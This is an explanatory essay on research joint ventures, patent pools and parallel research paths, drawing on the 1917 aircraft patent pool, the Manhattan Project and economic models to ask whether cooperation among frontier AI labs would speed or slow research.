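# Research Joint Ventures and Cooperative R&amp;D as Alternatives to Racing in AI

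## What rivals can pool, and what "faster" means

In a research joint venture, firms that stay rivals in the market carry out research together or share its results. A research consortium is a venture with many members and usually its own staff, laboratory or budget. One example is SEMATECH, which American chipmakers set up in 1987. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) observed that relations between firms are seldom all rivalry or all partnership. They pointed to a Japanese chip programme and an American computing consortium, whose members shared basic research but kept competing for customers.

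Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, now face a similar choice between racing one another, pooling some of their work, and agreeing to go more slowly. The usual case for pooling is that it lets firms share risks and costs, combine complementary skills, gain economies of scale and avoid needless duplication. *R&D cooperation or competition?* (Belleflamme, 2010) lists these benefits, sets against them the argument that rivalry spurs invention, and concludes that neither side clearly wins. Much of the difficulty is that "cooperation" covers several quite different agreements, and people who ask whether it makes research "faster" may mean different things by the word.

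### Paying twice and paying too little

Duplication is research that repeats what a rival has done or is doing and adds no new knowledge. Rivals duplicate research because they keep secrets. A firm that hides its results protects its lead but also hides its failures, so the next firm repeats them. Rivals also read the same papers and hear the same talks, so they tend to have the same ideas at about the same time.

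A nearly pure case of duplicated research occurred on July 23, 2026, when Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof about unclonable encryption, which protects messages by relying on the fact that an unknown quantum state can't be copied perfectly. Three hours and eighteen minutes later, Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, posted a proof of the same result. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, the two teams had worked separately from the same talk, and both credited the same AI model with the central idea. Scientific American identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The second effort probably added little beyond some extra assurance that the theorem is true.

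Two teams working on one problem can still be useful if they follow parallel paths, meaning different approaches pursued at the same time because nobody knows which will work. This raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but parallel paths are hard to tell from duplicated work. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute the permanent, a function of a grid of numbers. Anthropic's proof shows that a grid with n rows requires at least roughly exp((log n)^(4/3)) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3, a slightly weaker result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the techniques looked similar to him on a first reading.

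One of those efforts added almost nothing to what mathematicians ended up with. But neither lab could be sure of success beforehand, so a second attempt was a kind of insurance. It helps only to the extent that the approaches differ, since two teams using the same method are likely to fail together. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research, argues that rediscovering the same innovations in parallel dilutes the return on research, but also that competing solutions to one problem are unlikely to be identical and researchers can combine them.

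Duplication suggests that an industry does too much research, but an older worry is that it does too little. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, trace this worry to papers by Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. It is hard to keep others from using new knowledge, so the firm that pays for a discovery bears the whole cost but collects only part of the benefit. It therefore invests less than the discovery is worth to everyone. Economists call the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches rivals without payment a spillover, and write it as β, which runs from 0 (rivals get nothing) to 1 (they get everything). If β is 0.3, research that cuts the inventor's production cost by 10 dollars a unit cuts the rival's by 3 dollars.

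Even when a rival's findings leak completely, a firm needs people who understand the subject to use them. Leahy and Neary show that this requirement makes the effective spillover smaller than the raw one. Frontier labs employ plenty of such people, and their work is of a kind that leaks easily. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that spillovers are more frequent for intangible assets such as algorithms, and that nearly all AI research is intangible. It suggests that labs may undersupply safety research for this reason. Capability research, which makes models more able, can leak in the same way, but it also wins customers for the lab in the meantime.

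Sometimes a rumour is enough to start a race. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company began the work on September 1, after its researchers heard that others had solved two problems of the same rank. The rumour was not quite right, because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI's agents solved that problem too, and then about 10,000 of them spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, at a cost of several million dollars. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both teams relied heavily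 on a method that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed.

In this episode, the Spanish method was a spillover, and so was the news that a rival had made progress. The second Euler solution repeated a result, though Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said it was reached by totally different means. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted his team's approach to the full problem, while Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins. The race also produced something that neither side had in August.

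Competing firms can duplicate some research and leave other worthwhile research undone. Suppose there are two firms and two experiments, A and B, each of which costs 100 and lasts a year. A firm can keep the result of A secret, and that result is worth 120 to each firm that has it. So each firm runs A and gains 20, and the industry spends 200 to learn one thing. The result of B would leak at once and is worth 70 to each firm. Running B once would bring the two firms 140 in total for an outlay of 100, but a firm that ran it alone would lose 30 while its rival gained 70, so neither runs it. The industry could have run both experiments for the 200 it spent on running A twice.

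Real economies show some of each failing. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (2000) built a model of economic growth that includes duplication, spillovers and two other distortions: inventors fail to capture all the value they create, and new products destroy the profits of old ones. When they fitted the model to data, the economy typically did too little research, and the only exceptions involved the duplication effect. This result covers whole economies, and a handful of labs chasing the same few goals could well duplicate each other's work more than the average industry does.

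### Four things to pool

Rivals can share costs and equipment, as when two firms pay for one laboratory. They can also share results, decide together how much to spend, or decide together how fast to go. Economists have long distinguished some of these arrangements. In *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, for example, Kamien and Zang (1993) distinguish between firms that share information, firms that coordinate their investments, and firms that do both.

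The distinction matters because the agreements give firms different incentives. Suppose the two firms promise to share the result of A but not its cost. The firm that runs the experiment still gains 20, but a firm that waits gains 120, so each would prefer the other to go first. Silipo and Weiss (2001), in *Cooperation and Competition in R&D with Uncertainty and Spillovers*, reach the same conclusion in a more general setting, where two firms seek a discovery and spending more raises a firm's chance of making it. Without an agreement, extra effort may make a firm the sole owner or let it match a rival that has also succeeded. Under a promise to share, a firm's own success benefits it only when the rival has failed, and even then it has to split the market. Both firms therefore spend less than they would as competitors, unless all results would have leaked to the rival anyway.

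Sharing does bring an offsetting gain. If two firms each have an independent, even chance of making a discovery, sharing raises each firm's chance of ending up with it from one half to three quarters. The chance that at least one firm makes the discovery is three quarters with or without sharing. At unchanged budgets, then, sharing a finished result helps the laggard but doesn't improve the best technology. Sharing can advance the best technology only later, if the laggard builds on what it received.

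In Silipo and Weiss's model, joint laboratories always bring more investment than an agreement only to share results, because the partners no longer repeat each other's work. Firms that work in one laboratory can hardly avoid sharing results as well. Coordinated spending, in which firms set their research budgets to maximise joint profit, usually raises investment too. Firms can do this with or without sharing what they find. Silipo and Weiss call it "cost sharing", which is confusing because the firms agree on how much each will spend rather than splitting a bill.

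Partners who coordinate their R&D spending want profit and may well decide to spend more, whereas partners to an agreement on pace want a result to arrive later than it otherwise would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research. A common rule in this model sets the same limit on that share for every lab, and it does not require the labs to show each other their results.

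Familiar forms of cooperation combine these elements differently. In a patent pool, owners license their existing patents to one another, and often to outsiders, on set terms. They pool results but keep their laboratories and budgets separate. Members of a research consortium pool costs and equipment, and normally the results of the joint work. They set the consortium's budget together, but each still decides how much to spend on its own research. Open publication shares results with everyone, including people who contribute nothing, and requires no agreement. In a slowdown agreement, rivals make joint decisions about pace and may pool nothing else.

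Some agreements between labs do none of this. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no limit on the pace of development.

### Three measures of speed

"Faster" research may mean that firms spend more on it, that a particular result will arrive sooner, or that the best technology on a given date is better than it would have been. These three measures can change by very different amounts.

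Gan's model follows a lab from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, on a capability index that runs from 0 to 1. The numbers are an illustrative scenario, not a forecast. A lab that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research takes 18 months, while one that puts in 25 percent takes 22.1 months. Halving the share adds less than a quarter to the time for two reasons. Research in the model has diminishing returns, so quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace at a given capability. The lab's stock of chips also doubles every six months whatever it does, so a slower lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

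At month 18, the faster lab has reached 1, while the slower one is at about 0.44 according to Gan's equations. The gap is so wide because better models speed up research, and the faster lab covers the second half of the index in only about three months. The same decision therefore halves the rate of research effort, delays the result by 23 percent, and cuts the level at month 18 by more than half. The total computing power that the slower lab uses for capability research on the way to 1 is only about 15 percent lower, because it works for longer and with more chips.

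The same comparison works for pooling. At first, the two firms each run experiment A separately. If they instead run it once and split the cost, they free 100, which they can keep or spend on experiment B. They could also agree to spread the single experiment over two years.

| What the firms do | Spent in year 1 | Result A arrives | Known at end of year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A separately | 200 | End of year 1 | A |
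| Pool, and keep the saving | 100 | End of year 1 | A |
| Pool, and run B as well | 200 | End of year 1 | A and B |
| Pool, and agree to go at half speed | 50 | End of year 2 | Nothing yet |

A firm that keeps the saving halves its research spending without slowing progress, though anyone who looked only at budgets would call that a slowdown. If the partners spend the saving on B instead, budgets stay the same and the industry learns twice as much. The effect of ending duplication on the pace of research therefore depends on what the partners do with the money.

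In this example they would run B, because each would pay half the cost, 50, for a result worth 70. If B were worth only 40 to each, they would save the 100 instead. Pooling speeds research only when the partners have a second experiment worth more to them together than it costs, and when their separate teams would otherwise have run the same first experiment. If the teams would have tried different approaches, closing one to save money would lower the odds of success.

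Pooling may also change how much research the partners want to do. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin gave an example in which firms that set research budgets jointly spend more if spillovers are large, though they noted that one would naturally expect cooperation to reduce spending by removing wasteful duplication. Gan's labs might slow down instead. Sharing knowledge would make each advance easier, but if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and the labs would lose much of their reason to hurry. Since 1917 firms and governments have tried most of these arrangements in aircraft, chips, software and AI, and their experience is the best available evidence on when cooperation speeds or slows research.

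## The aircraft patent pool of 1917 and other early pools

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a fixed number of years, so rivals who want to build on each other's work may need each other's permission. Getting permission is hardest in a patent thicket, where several owners hold overlapping patents and a manufacturer must license all of them. A patent pool is one solution, and American aircraft makers formed the best-known one in 1917 under government pressure.

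### How royalties stack up

Suppose aircraft makers pass patent royalties on to buyers in full. Buyers would take 1,200 planes a year with no royalties, and one fewer for every dollar of royalty per plane. If one firm owns every patent that a plane needs, it earns the most by charging $600 a plane. Makers then sell 600 planes a year, and the owner collects $360,000.

If the patents are instead divided among three firms, any of which can block production, each firm sets its own charge. When two of them charge $300 per plane each, buyers would take 600 planes with no third charge, and 600 − r planes if the third firm charges r. The third firm earns r × (600 − r), which is largest when r is also $300. Makers then owe $900 on every plane and sell only 300.

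| Separate owners | Each asks | Total royalty per plane | Planes sold | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $600 | 600 | $360,000 |
| 2 | $400 | $800 | 400 | $320,000 |
| 3 | $300 | $900 | 300 | $270,000 |
| 5 | $200 | $1,000 | 200 | $200,000 |

A patent owner who raises its price keeps all of the extra royalty but shares the loss from lower sales with the other owners. This leaves buyers and makers worse off, as well as the owners, who would earn more by pricing the patents as a bundle. A pool has the opposite effect when the patents cover rival ways of doing the same job, because competition would have pushed royalties down and a pool that set one price would push them up.

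Bargaining can go worse than the table suggests. Bittlingmayer (1988) points out in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* that when each patent is useless without the rest, any single owner can hold out for almost the entire gain. Without a pool, n firms with one patent each may also have to negotiate n × (n − 1) separate royalty schedules, or 56 for the eight firms that founded the aircraft pool.

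### From the Wright suit to the pool

Orville and Wilbur Wright kept their 1903 machine level by twisting its wings in opposite directions. They received a patent in 1906 and argued that it covered any device that moved the two sides of the wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, an engine builder, used hinged flaps called ailerons instead, and the Wrights sued him in 1909. A court ordered him to stop in January 1910, but he posted a bond and the appeals court soon lifted the order.

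The Wright side finally won its patent suit against Curtiss in January 1914. Curtiss then hired W. Benton Crisp, who had been Henry Ford's lawyer in a similar fight over the patent on the car. Curtiss made a small change to how his ailerons worked on Crisp's advice, and the Wright company had to start a new suit.

Orville Wright sold the company in October 1915. *The Patent Pool*, an account on a website about the Wright brothers, reports that the buyers paid between $250,000 and $500,000 for the patent. On December 18, 1916, the firm, by then called Wright-Martin, wrote to all the major American aircraft makers asking for 5 percent of the cost of each plane, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The minimum mattered most to small firms. A maker needed $200,000 of business a year before 5 percent came to $10,000, and one that built five planes a year could owe $2,000 on each.

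By January 1917 the army and navy expected to buy many planes. That month Franklin Roosevelt, the assistant secretary of the navy, asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body, to look into the patents. Charles Walcott, who ran its executive committee, advised President Wilson to buy the patents or condemn them (take them by law and pay compensation). Congress set aside $1 million for this in March. NACA then proposed a pool with a royalty of 1.25 percent. The manufacturers resisted, but the government could take their patents and was about to place enormous orders. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and immediately received multi-million-dollar contracts.

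The pool, which Crisp had largely designed, began in July 1917 as the Manufacturers Aircraft Association. Any "responsible" manufacturer could join for $1,000. Members then paid $200 for each plane they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association. Payments to each of the two firms would end when it had received $2 million or when its main patent expired, whichever came first. Once Wright-Martin's payments ended, Curtiss's share would rise to $175.

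In return, members could use all of each other's patents on aircraft structures, 130 of them at the start, and any they obtained later. The agreement did not cover engines or instruments. A firm could leave, but the patents it had already contributed remained in the pool.

Free use had one important exception. A member with a new patent of "striking character", or one that had cost a great deal to develop, could ask three arbitrators for a royalty. Between 1929 and 1935 members brought 159 patents to arbitration. The arbitrators refused payment for 87 and granted it for 51, and the other 21 were apparently still pending.

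The government soon asked for better terms. In 1918 the navy secretary mentioned condemnation again, and the association halved its royalty. By 1933 the Wright and Curtiss companies had each collected their $2 million, while all other patent owners together had received $360,000.

Critics called the association an "air trust", and by one witness's count officials investigated it at least twenty times before 1936. Bittlingmayer lists a series of clearances, but the Justice Department sued in 1972, arguing that the agreement reduced competition in research. One official, Donald Baker, described the agreement as "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". The members agreed to dissolve the pool in 1975, nine years before Congress eased antitrust law for joint research.

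### Had the patents held up American aviation?

Many histories say the pool rescued American aviation from the Wright brothers' lawsuits. Americans had invented the aeroplane, yet US airmen went to war mostly in European designs, and writers blamed the lawsuits. *The Anti Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) cites two economists who held that the brothers blocked innovation for nearly twenty years. That claim can't be right as stated, because the pool was formed only eleven years after the patent was granted.

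Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that there was no hold-up at all, meaning that patent owners did not threaten to block production to extract a high price. In their account, officials made up the crisis to persuade Congress to authorise condemnation of the patents, then used that threat and the government's position as dominant buyer to force royalties down.

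Barnett checked nearly all of their primary sources and largely agreed. Curtiss kept building planes throughout the litigation, and between 1909 and 1917 he sold 232 to the American military, while the Wright company sold 26. At least 23 new manufacturers entered the industry in 1909 and 64 in 1911. By 1914, courts had interpreted a 1910 law to mean that a patent owner could seek money from the government but could not stop a contractor from building planes for it.

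A shortage of customers explains the American lag better. According to Barnett, Germany and France each spent $22 million on military aviation between 1908 and 1913, while the United States spent $430,000. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, uses slightly different figures and ranks the United States thirteenth in the world, behind Chile and Greece. American output jumped to more than 14,000 planes in 1918, after the pool began, but military budgets jumped too. By 1922 the budgets had collapsed and output had fallen to 263 planes, even though the pool was still running.

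*How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth*, an Oxford University Press summary of Katznelson and Howells's case, puts the royalty to the Wright patent's owner at 1 percent. In the same year, Congress treated 5 percent as a fair royalty for a single enemy-owned patent.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The number of new manufacturers fell from 64 in 1911 to 19 in 1914. The decline began before the Wrights' decisive victories in court, so poor demand may account for it, but it still suggests an industry with problems. The 1910 law protected only sales to the American government, which by Barnett's own figures made up about 15 percent of the industry's sales in 1915 and 35 percent in 1916. Most of the business was therefore open to an injunction until the country entered the war. The Oxford summary also maintains that the Wrights never enjoined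 Curtiss's manufacturing, but courts did issue orders against him, which he got around.

Matt Levy, a patent lawyer for a technology trade association, published the most direct reply to Katznelson and Howells in *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (Patent Progress, 2015). He objected that they had traced the $10,000 demand only to unsupported government letters. He found it in the *New York Times* of December 19, 1916, where Wright-Martin's president remarked that firms unable to pay $10,000 could not make good planes. A trade paper at the time called the terms practically prohibitive for most American builders. Levy also quoted a 1914 newspaper report that aviation had been dormant since the Wrights' victory because everyone in the business was afraid to move.

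Levy is right about the demand, which Barnett also cites. But it came less than four months before the United States entered the war, and the government was seeking a way around it within weeks, so it hardly had time to stop anyone from building aircraft. The 1914 report is better evidence of fear, though Curtiss's sales reached $6 million in 1915.

The evidence supports neither the claim that patents stalled American aviation nor the claim that the patent problem was invented. Wright-Martin was asking for terms that could have driven small firms out, and according to Bittlingmayer, some manufacturers hesitated to take government contracts for fear of lawsuits. The patent owners might have settled privately, since the Wright company tried to merge with Curtiss in 1916 and gave up for fear of antitrust law, so the government's clearest effect was on the price of using the patents.

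### Do pool members stop inventing?

It is harder to see why manufacturers would give away inventions they hadn't made yet. Bittlingmayer's answer is that charging for patents wastes some of their value. In his example, a firm that licenses out a patent collects three-eighths of its value to the other firms, those firms keep another three-eighths, and clumsy pricing destroys the remaining quarter. Under free exchange, a firm gives up the three-eighths it would have collected on its own patents and gains the missing five-eighths on everyone else's. It benefits if the others' patents are worth more to it than 60 percent of what its own are worth to them. A firm with one extremely valuable patent doesn't meet this condition, which is probably why Wright-Martin and Curtiss had to be paid to join.

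Aircraft kept improving under the pool, despite the worry that free exchange makes inventing less rewarding. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, reports that operating costs per seat-mile fell tenfold between 1933 and 1970, while the pool was in force. Competition also remained fierce. Douglas's share of the American airline fleet rose from zero in 1932 to 93 percent in 1944, then fell to 27 percent in 1965.

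The pool contributed little to this progress, though, and progress might have been faster without it. Mowery finds little evidence that patents much influenced the pace of innovation in commercial aircraft. The Defense Department paid for about three-quarters of the industry's research between 1945 and 1982, and a firm with a military research contract has a reason to invent regardless of the royalty rules.

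NACA also did research that the whole industry could use. It tested full-size aircraft in its wind tunnels and developed an engine cover that cut drag by nearly 75 percent. It left the cover unpatented, and Douglas used it in the DC-3. This work pooled research itself, which the patent agreement never required. A committee advising NACA's successor, NASA, which Mowery notes was not a disinterested source, later estimated that without the agency's aeronautics programme firms would spend nearly $1 billion more (in 1972 dollars) on duplicated work over ten years.

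Bittlingmayer found that the pool covered only 121 of the 1,548 aerospace patents that the United States issued between 1968 and 1972, and took this as a sign that the pool had not monopolised innovation. The figure is equally consistent with members having lost interest in patenting. In the areas where the pool had the highest share of patents, outsiders held nearly all the others, as one would expect in that case.

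The Sewing Machine Combination, the first American patent pool, is a cleaner test because no government was paying for the research. It lasted from 1856 to 1877. Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation*, examined patenting around the life of the pool and found that the pool appears to have discouraged invention, especially among members.

Falling patent counts alone would not prove that innovation slowed, because a firm that can use its rivals' patents has less reason to patent its own ideas, even if it has just as many. Lampe and Moser therefore also measured how many stitches per minute the sewing machines could sew, and the results also suggested a slowdown. In *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation* (2011), they examined patents and innovations by new firms. They found signs that the pool discouraged work on the pooled technology, although theory predicted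 that it would encourage such work and draw effort away from substitutes.

A result from one industry could be due to chance, so Lampe and Moser next studied pools formed in twenty industries in the 1930s, when New Deal officials tolerated pools that antitrust enforcers would normally have attacked. Written Description's *Lampe Moser on Patent Pools* (2012) reports their main finding, that patenting fell 16 percent after a pool was created. This is the broadest evidence against pools, although it relies on patent counts and includes no measure of technical performance such as stitches per minute.

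Oil refining is a more encouraging case. Refiners fought over patents on "cracking", which uses heat to split heavy oil into petrol, and settled most of their disputes through pools and cross-licences from 1921. Barnett reports that research spending grew quickly. The capacity of a commercial cracking unit rose from 88.5 barrels a day in 1913 to 6,750 in 1938, and royalties on the main processes fell from 17 cents a barrel to 4 cents by 1955. Some of that growth came before the pools, and there is no comparison group, so the figures show that pools and rapid progress can coexist, but not that one caused the other.

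The refiners' history also provides an argument for leaving patent licences expensive. The Houdry company asked so much for its cracking process that potential customers developed another process, fluid catalytic cracking, to avoid paying. A cheap licence would have removed that reason to look for an alternative. But inventing around a patent is often close to pure duplication. Bittlingmayer mentions that IBM spent millions of dollars inventing around Xerox's copier patents, and that a quarter of the project's budget went to patent lawyers.

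A pool lets manufacturers use existing inventions, but it can either encourage or discourage new research. Suppose an improvement costs one of five manufacturers 15 to develop and is worth 10 to each of them. With an ordinary patent, the inventor gains 10 from its own use and, at Bittlingmayer's three-eighths of the others' gains, another 15 from the other four, so it develops the improvement. In a royalty-free pool it gains only the 10, so it does not. But if the improvement also depends on rivals' patents, for which they would charge the inventor 12, the ordinary patent leaves it with 13, less than the development cost. A pool that gives it free use of those patents and an arbitrated award of 6 leaves it with 16, which is enough to justify the research.

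## Parallel research paths, from the Manhattan Project to the 1980s

The aircraft patent pool let manufacturers use each other's inventions, but each still chose its own research. Rivals who pool their research must decide how many approaches to try. Pursuing one approach instead of several in parallel saves money, but a dropped approach might have been the one that worked, or worked soonest. Economists began to study this choice in the 1950s, and one of their standard examples was the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme.

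### The race inside the Manhattan Project

A bomb needed fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and physicists knew of two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and engineers would have to separate it from a chemically identical form that is only about 1 percent heavier. Nuclear reactors could produce plutonium, but in early 1942 nobody had built a working reactor.

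According to *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011), officials in May 1942 were backing five ways of producing fissile material and expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, thought all five looked equally promising but might finish six months or a year apart. In a letter, he warned his colleague Vannevar Bush that by dropping two or three of them they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the letter and traces what happened to each path.

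General Leslie Groves, who took over the project later that year, knew little more. In October he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for a bomb, and they said within a factor of ten. Groves felt like a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He decided that if one method was good and another was promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money.

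A single organisation, with one purpose and pooled resources, pursued rival methods at the same time. According to the Nuclear Museum, Bush gave Harold Urey at Columbia the diffusion and centrifuge methods of separating uranium, and gave Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley an electromagnetic method and work on plutonium. Plutonium was a particularly good hedge because it had different risks. Scientists understood uranium-235 quite well but had great trouble separating it, while plutonium was fairly easy to separate chemically from uranium but otherwise almost unknown.

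By the spring of 1944, the Manhattan Project had problems with both uranium and plutonium. Neither of the two uranium methods then in use was enriching the metal enough. The first plutonium from a reactor underwent spontaneous fission five times as fast as earlier samples, which ruled out using it in the simple "gun" bomb, in which conventional explosives drive one piece of material into another. The gun design still suited uranium, but the project lacked sufficiently enriched uranium and had no design for a plutonium bomb.

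Two minor paths rescued the project. A small group at the Los Alamos laboratory had been studying implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides, as a backup to the gun design. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, shifted most of the laboratory's resources to implosion within two weeks. He also suggested using thermal diffusion, a separation method the project had rejected as unpromising but Philip Abelson had kept developing for the navy. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant.

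Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, but that was enough to make the other plants more productive. By April 1945 the uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in turn. Lenfle concludes that the usual picture of a parallel strategy, in which a manager starts several paths and picks a winner, leaves out the useful options of combining paths and adding new ones. Combining was easier because the government controlled every plant, whereas three rival firms would first have had to agree on licences and supply contracts.

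### What another path adds

Suppose each research path has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem. Three independent paths all fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so at least one succeeds about 66 percent of the time. In general, if n independent paths each have a chance p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If all the teams use the same method and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30 percent however many teams there are.

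Extra paths can also produce a result sooner. Suppose instead that every path will eventually work, but is equally likely to take any time between 2 and 10 years. With n paths, the expected wait for the first success is 2 + 8/(n + 1) years.

| Paths | Chance of success, independent | Chance of success, identical | Expected wait, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 6.0 years |
| 2 | 51% | 30% | 4.7 years |
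| 3 | 66% | 30% | 4.0 years |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 3.6 years |
| 5 | 83% | 30% | 3.3 years |

Each additional path raises the chance of success by less than the one before, so the right number of paths depends on how much success is worth. If success is worth 100 and each path costs 10, the fourth path adds 10.3 percentage points and is just worth funding, while the fifth adds 7.2 and is not. If success is worth 200, six paths are worth funding.

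Most real projects are only partly independent. Two teams may use different methods that rest on the same untested assumption. If there is an even chance that two paths will succeed or fail together, adding the second raises the probability of success from 30 percent to about 40 percent, rather than the 51 percent expected from independent paths. The second team costs just as much but provides half the benefit.

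The waiting times in the table also assume that every path has a full team. If one team has to split into three and each path takes one and a half times as long as a result, the expected first success moves from 4 years back to 6 and the gain disappears. In Gan's model of AI labs, quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, so the expected first success from three paths sharing one path's resources would take 6.9 years. Parallel paths of this kind therefore save time only with extra money, or where research has steeper diminishing returns than Gan assumed.

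### Starting several and dropping the losers

Richard Nelson was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. His main insight was that a manager can start several designs, learn from the early results, and pay for full development of only the best. This can make sense because estimates of cost and performance are least reliable at the start of a project, when work is also cheapest. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends this approach most strongly when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which design is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

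Nelson's better-known 1961 article illustrated the argument with a fighter aircraft, and Scherer reproduces the numbers. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. Otherwise the design is poor but can be made to work with another $100 million and 50 months.

With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor falls to 36 percent, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million. The second prototype lowers the expected total cost because it makes expensive development less likely, and it also saves about seven months.

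| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

If the air force would pay $1 million to save a month, building three prototypes at once is the best of Nelson's plans. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the plan in the last row, in which the air force builds one prototype and, if the design is poor, abandons it and tries again, up to a total of three attempts. This is the cheapest and slowest plan in the table. Building three at once costs $10.4 million more and saves 19 months, so it pays if a month is worth more than about $540,000.

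Trying approaches one at a time also lets a team learn from earlier failures, an advantage that is not included in these numbers. Scherer's calculations favour a mixture of parallel and sequential trials. When each trial had only a 1 percent chance of success, spreading trials over two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, but third and fourth rounds added little.

Single firms have often followed this strategy. In 1934 DuPont made 81 different polyamides, the family of compounds that includes nylon, and experimented further with five of them. According to ESMT Berlin, a business school, Sony reportedly pursued 20 to 30 video recorder projects, knowing that only some would reach the market.

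Nelson went further in 1961 and warned against "damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". His aircraft example doesn't fully support that warning, because in it a single buyer pays for all the prototypes and picks the winner. The Manhattan Project was run the same way. Competing firms choose their paths for their own profit and may not choose the mix that such a buyer would.

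### Do rivals crowd onto the same path?

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, showed in a model that two competing firms choose projects that are too similar. The model assumes that each firm chooses from a range of projects laid out along a line. Projects close together tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects, towards the ends, cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the firm that produces it collects its full value.

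Suppose two teams are looking for a discovery worth 100. The popular approach has a 30 percent chance of working, and an unusual one has an independent 15 percent chance. If both teams take the popular approach, they succeed or fail together and split any prize, so each expects 0.3 × 50 = 15. A team that switched to the unusual approach would collect 100 if it succeeded alone and 50 if its rival also succeeded. It would expect only 0.15 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50) = 12.75, so neither team switches.

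Yet the switch would have raised the chance of a discovery from 30 to 40.5 percent. The team that moved would have lost 2.25, while its rival would have gained 12.75 because, when it succeeded, it would usually have been alone. Dasgupta and Maskin trace the bias to firms ignoring this benefit to their rivals. A firm that tries something different makes its rival's success more valuable but earns nothing for doing so.

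The bias has limits. In the example, a team switches on its own once the unusual approach has at least about an 18 percent chance of success, even though that is far below 30 percent. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, studied a similar winner-take-all game in which competitors choose how risky their research is, or how closely it is correlated with their rival's. They found that neither firms nor society prefer more or less correlation for its own sake, but that firms may still take the wrong amount of risk, depending on how lopsided the distribution of results is. This fits Dasgupta and Maskin's finding, because their firms choose similar projects only to avoid the extra cost of unusual ones. Dasgupta and Maskin note that without that cost, the firms' projects would differ as much as society would want.

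Dasgupta and Maskin also found, as did the race models of the period, that competitors spend too much to improve their chances of winning. When many outcomes near the top of the range are likely, competitors also take too much risk. Because choosing projects that are too similar harms society differently from overspending, the model does not settle whether competition produces too much research overall.

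Competition after the discovery also affects which approach teams choose. Suppose that when both teams succeed, they compete for customers and each earns 20 instead of 50. A team that stays on the popular approach then expects to earn 6, and one that switches expects 11.4, so the teams choose different approaches. *The road not taken*, an article in the RAND Journal of Economics, reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where fiercer competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication.

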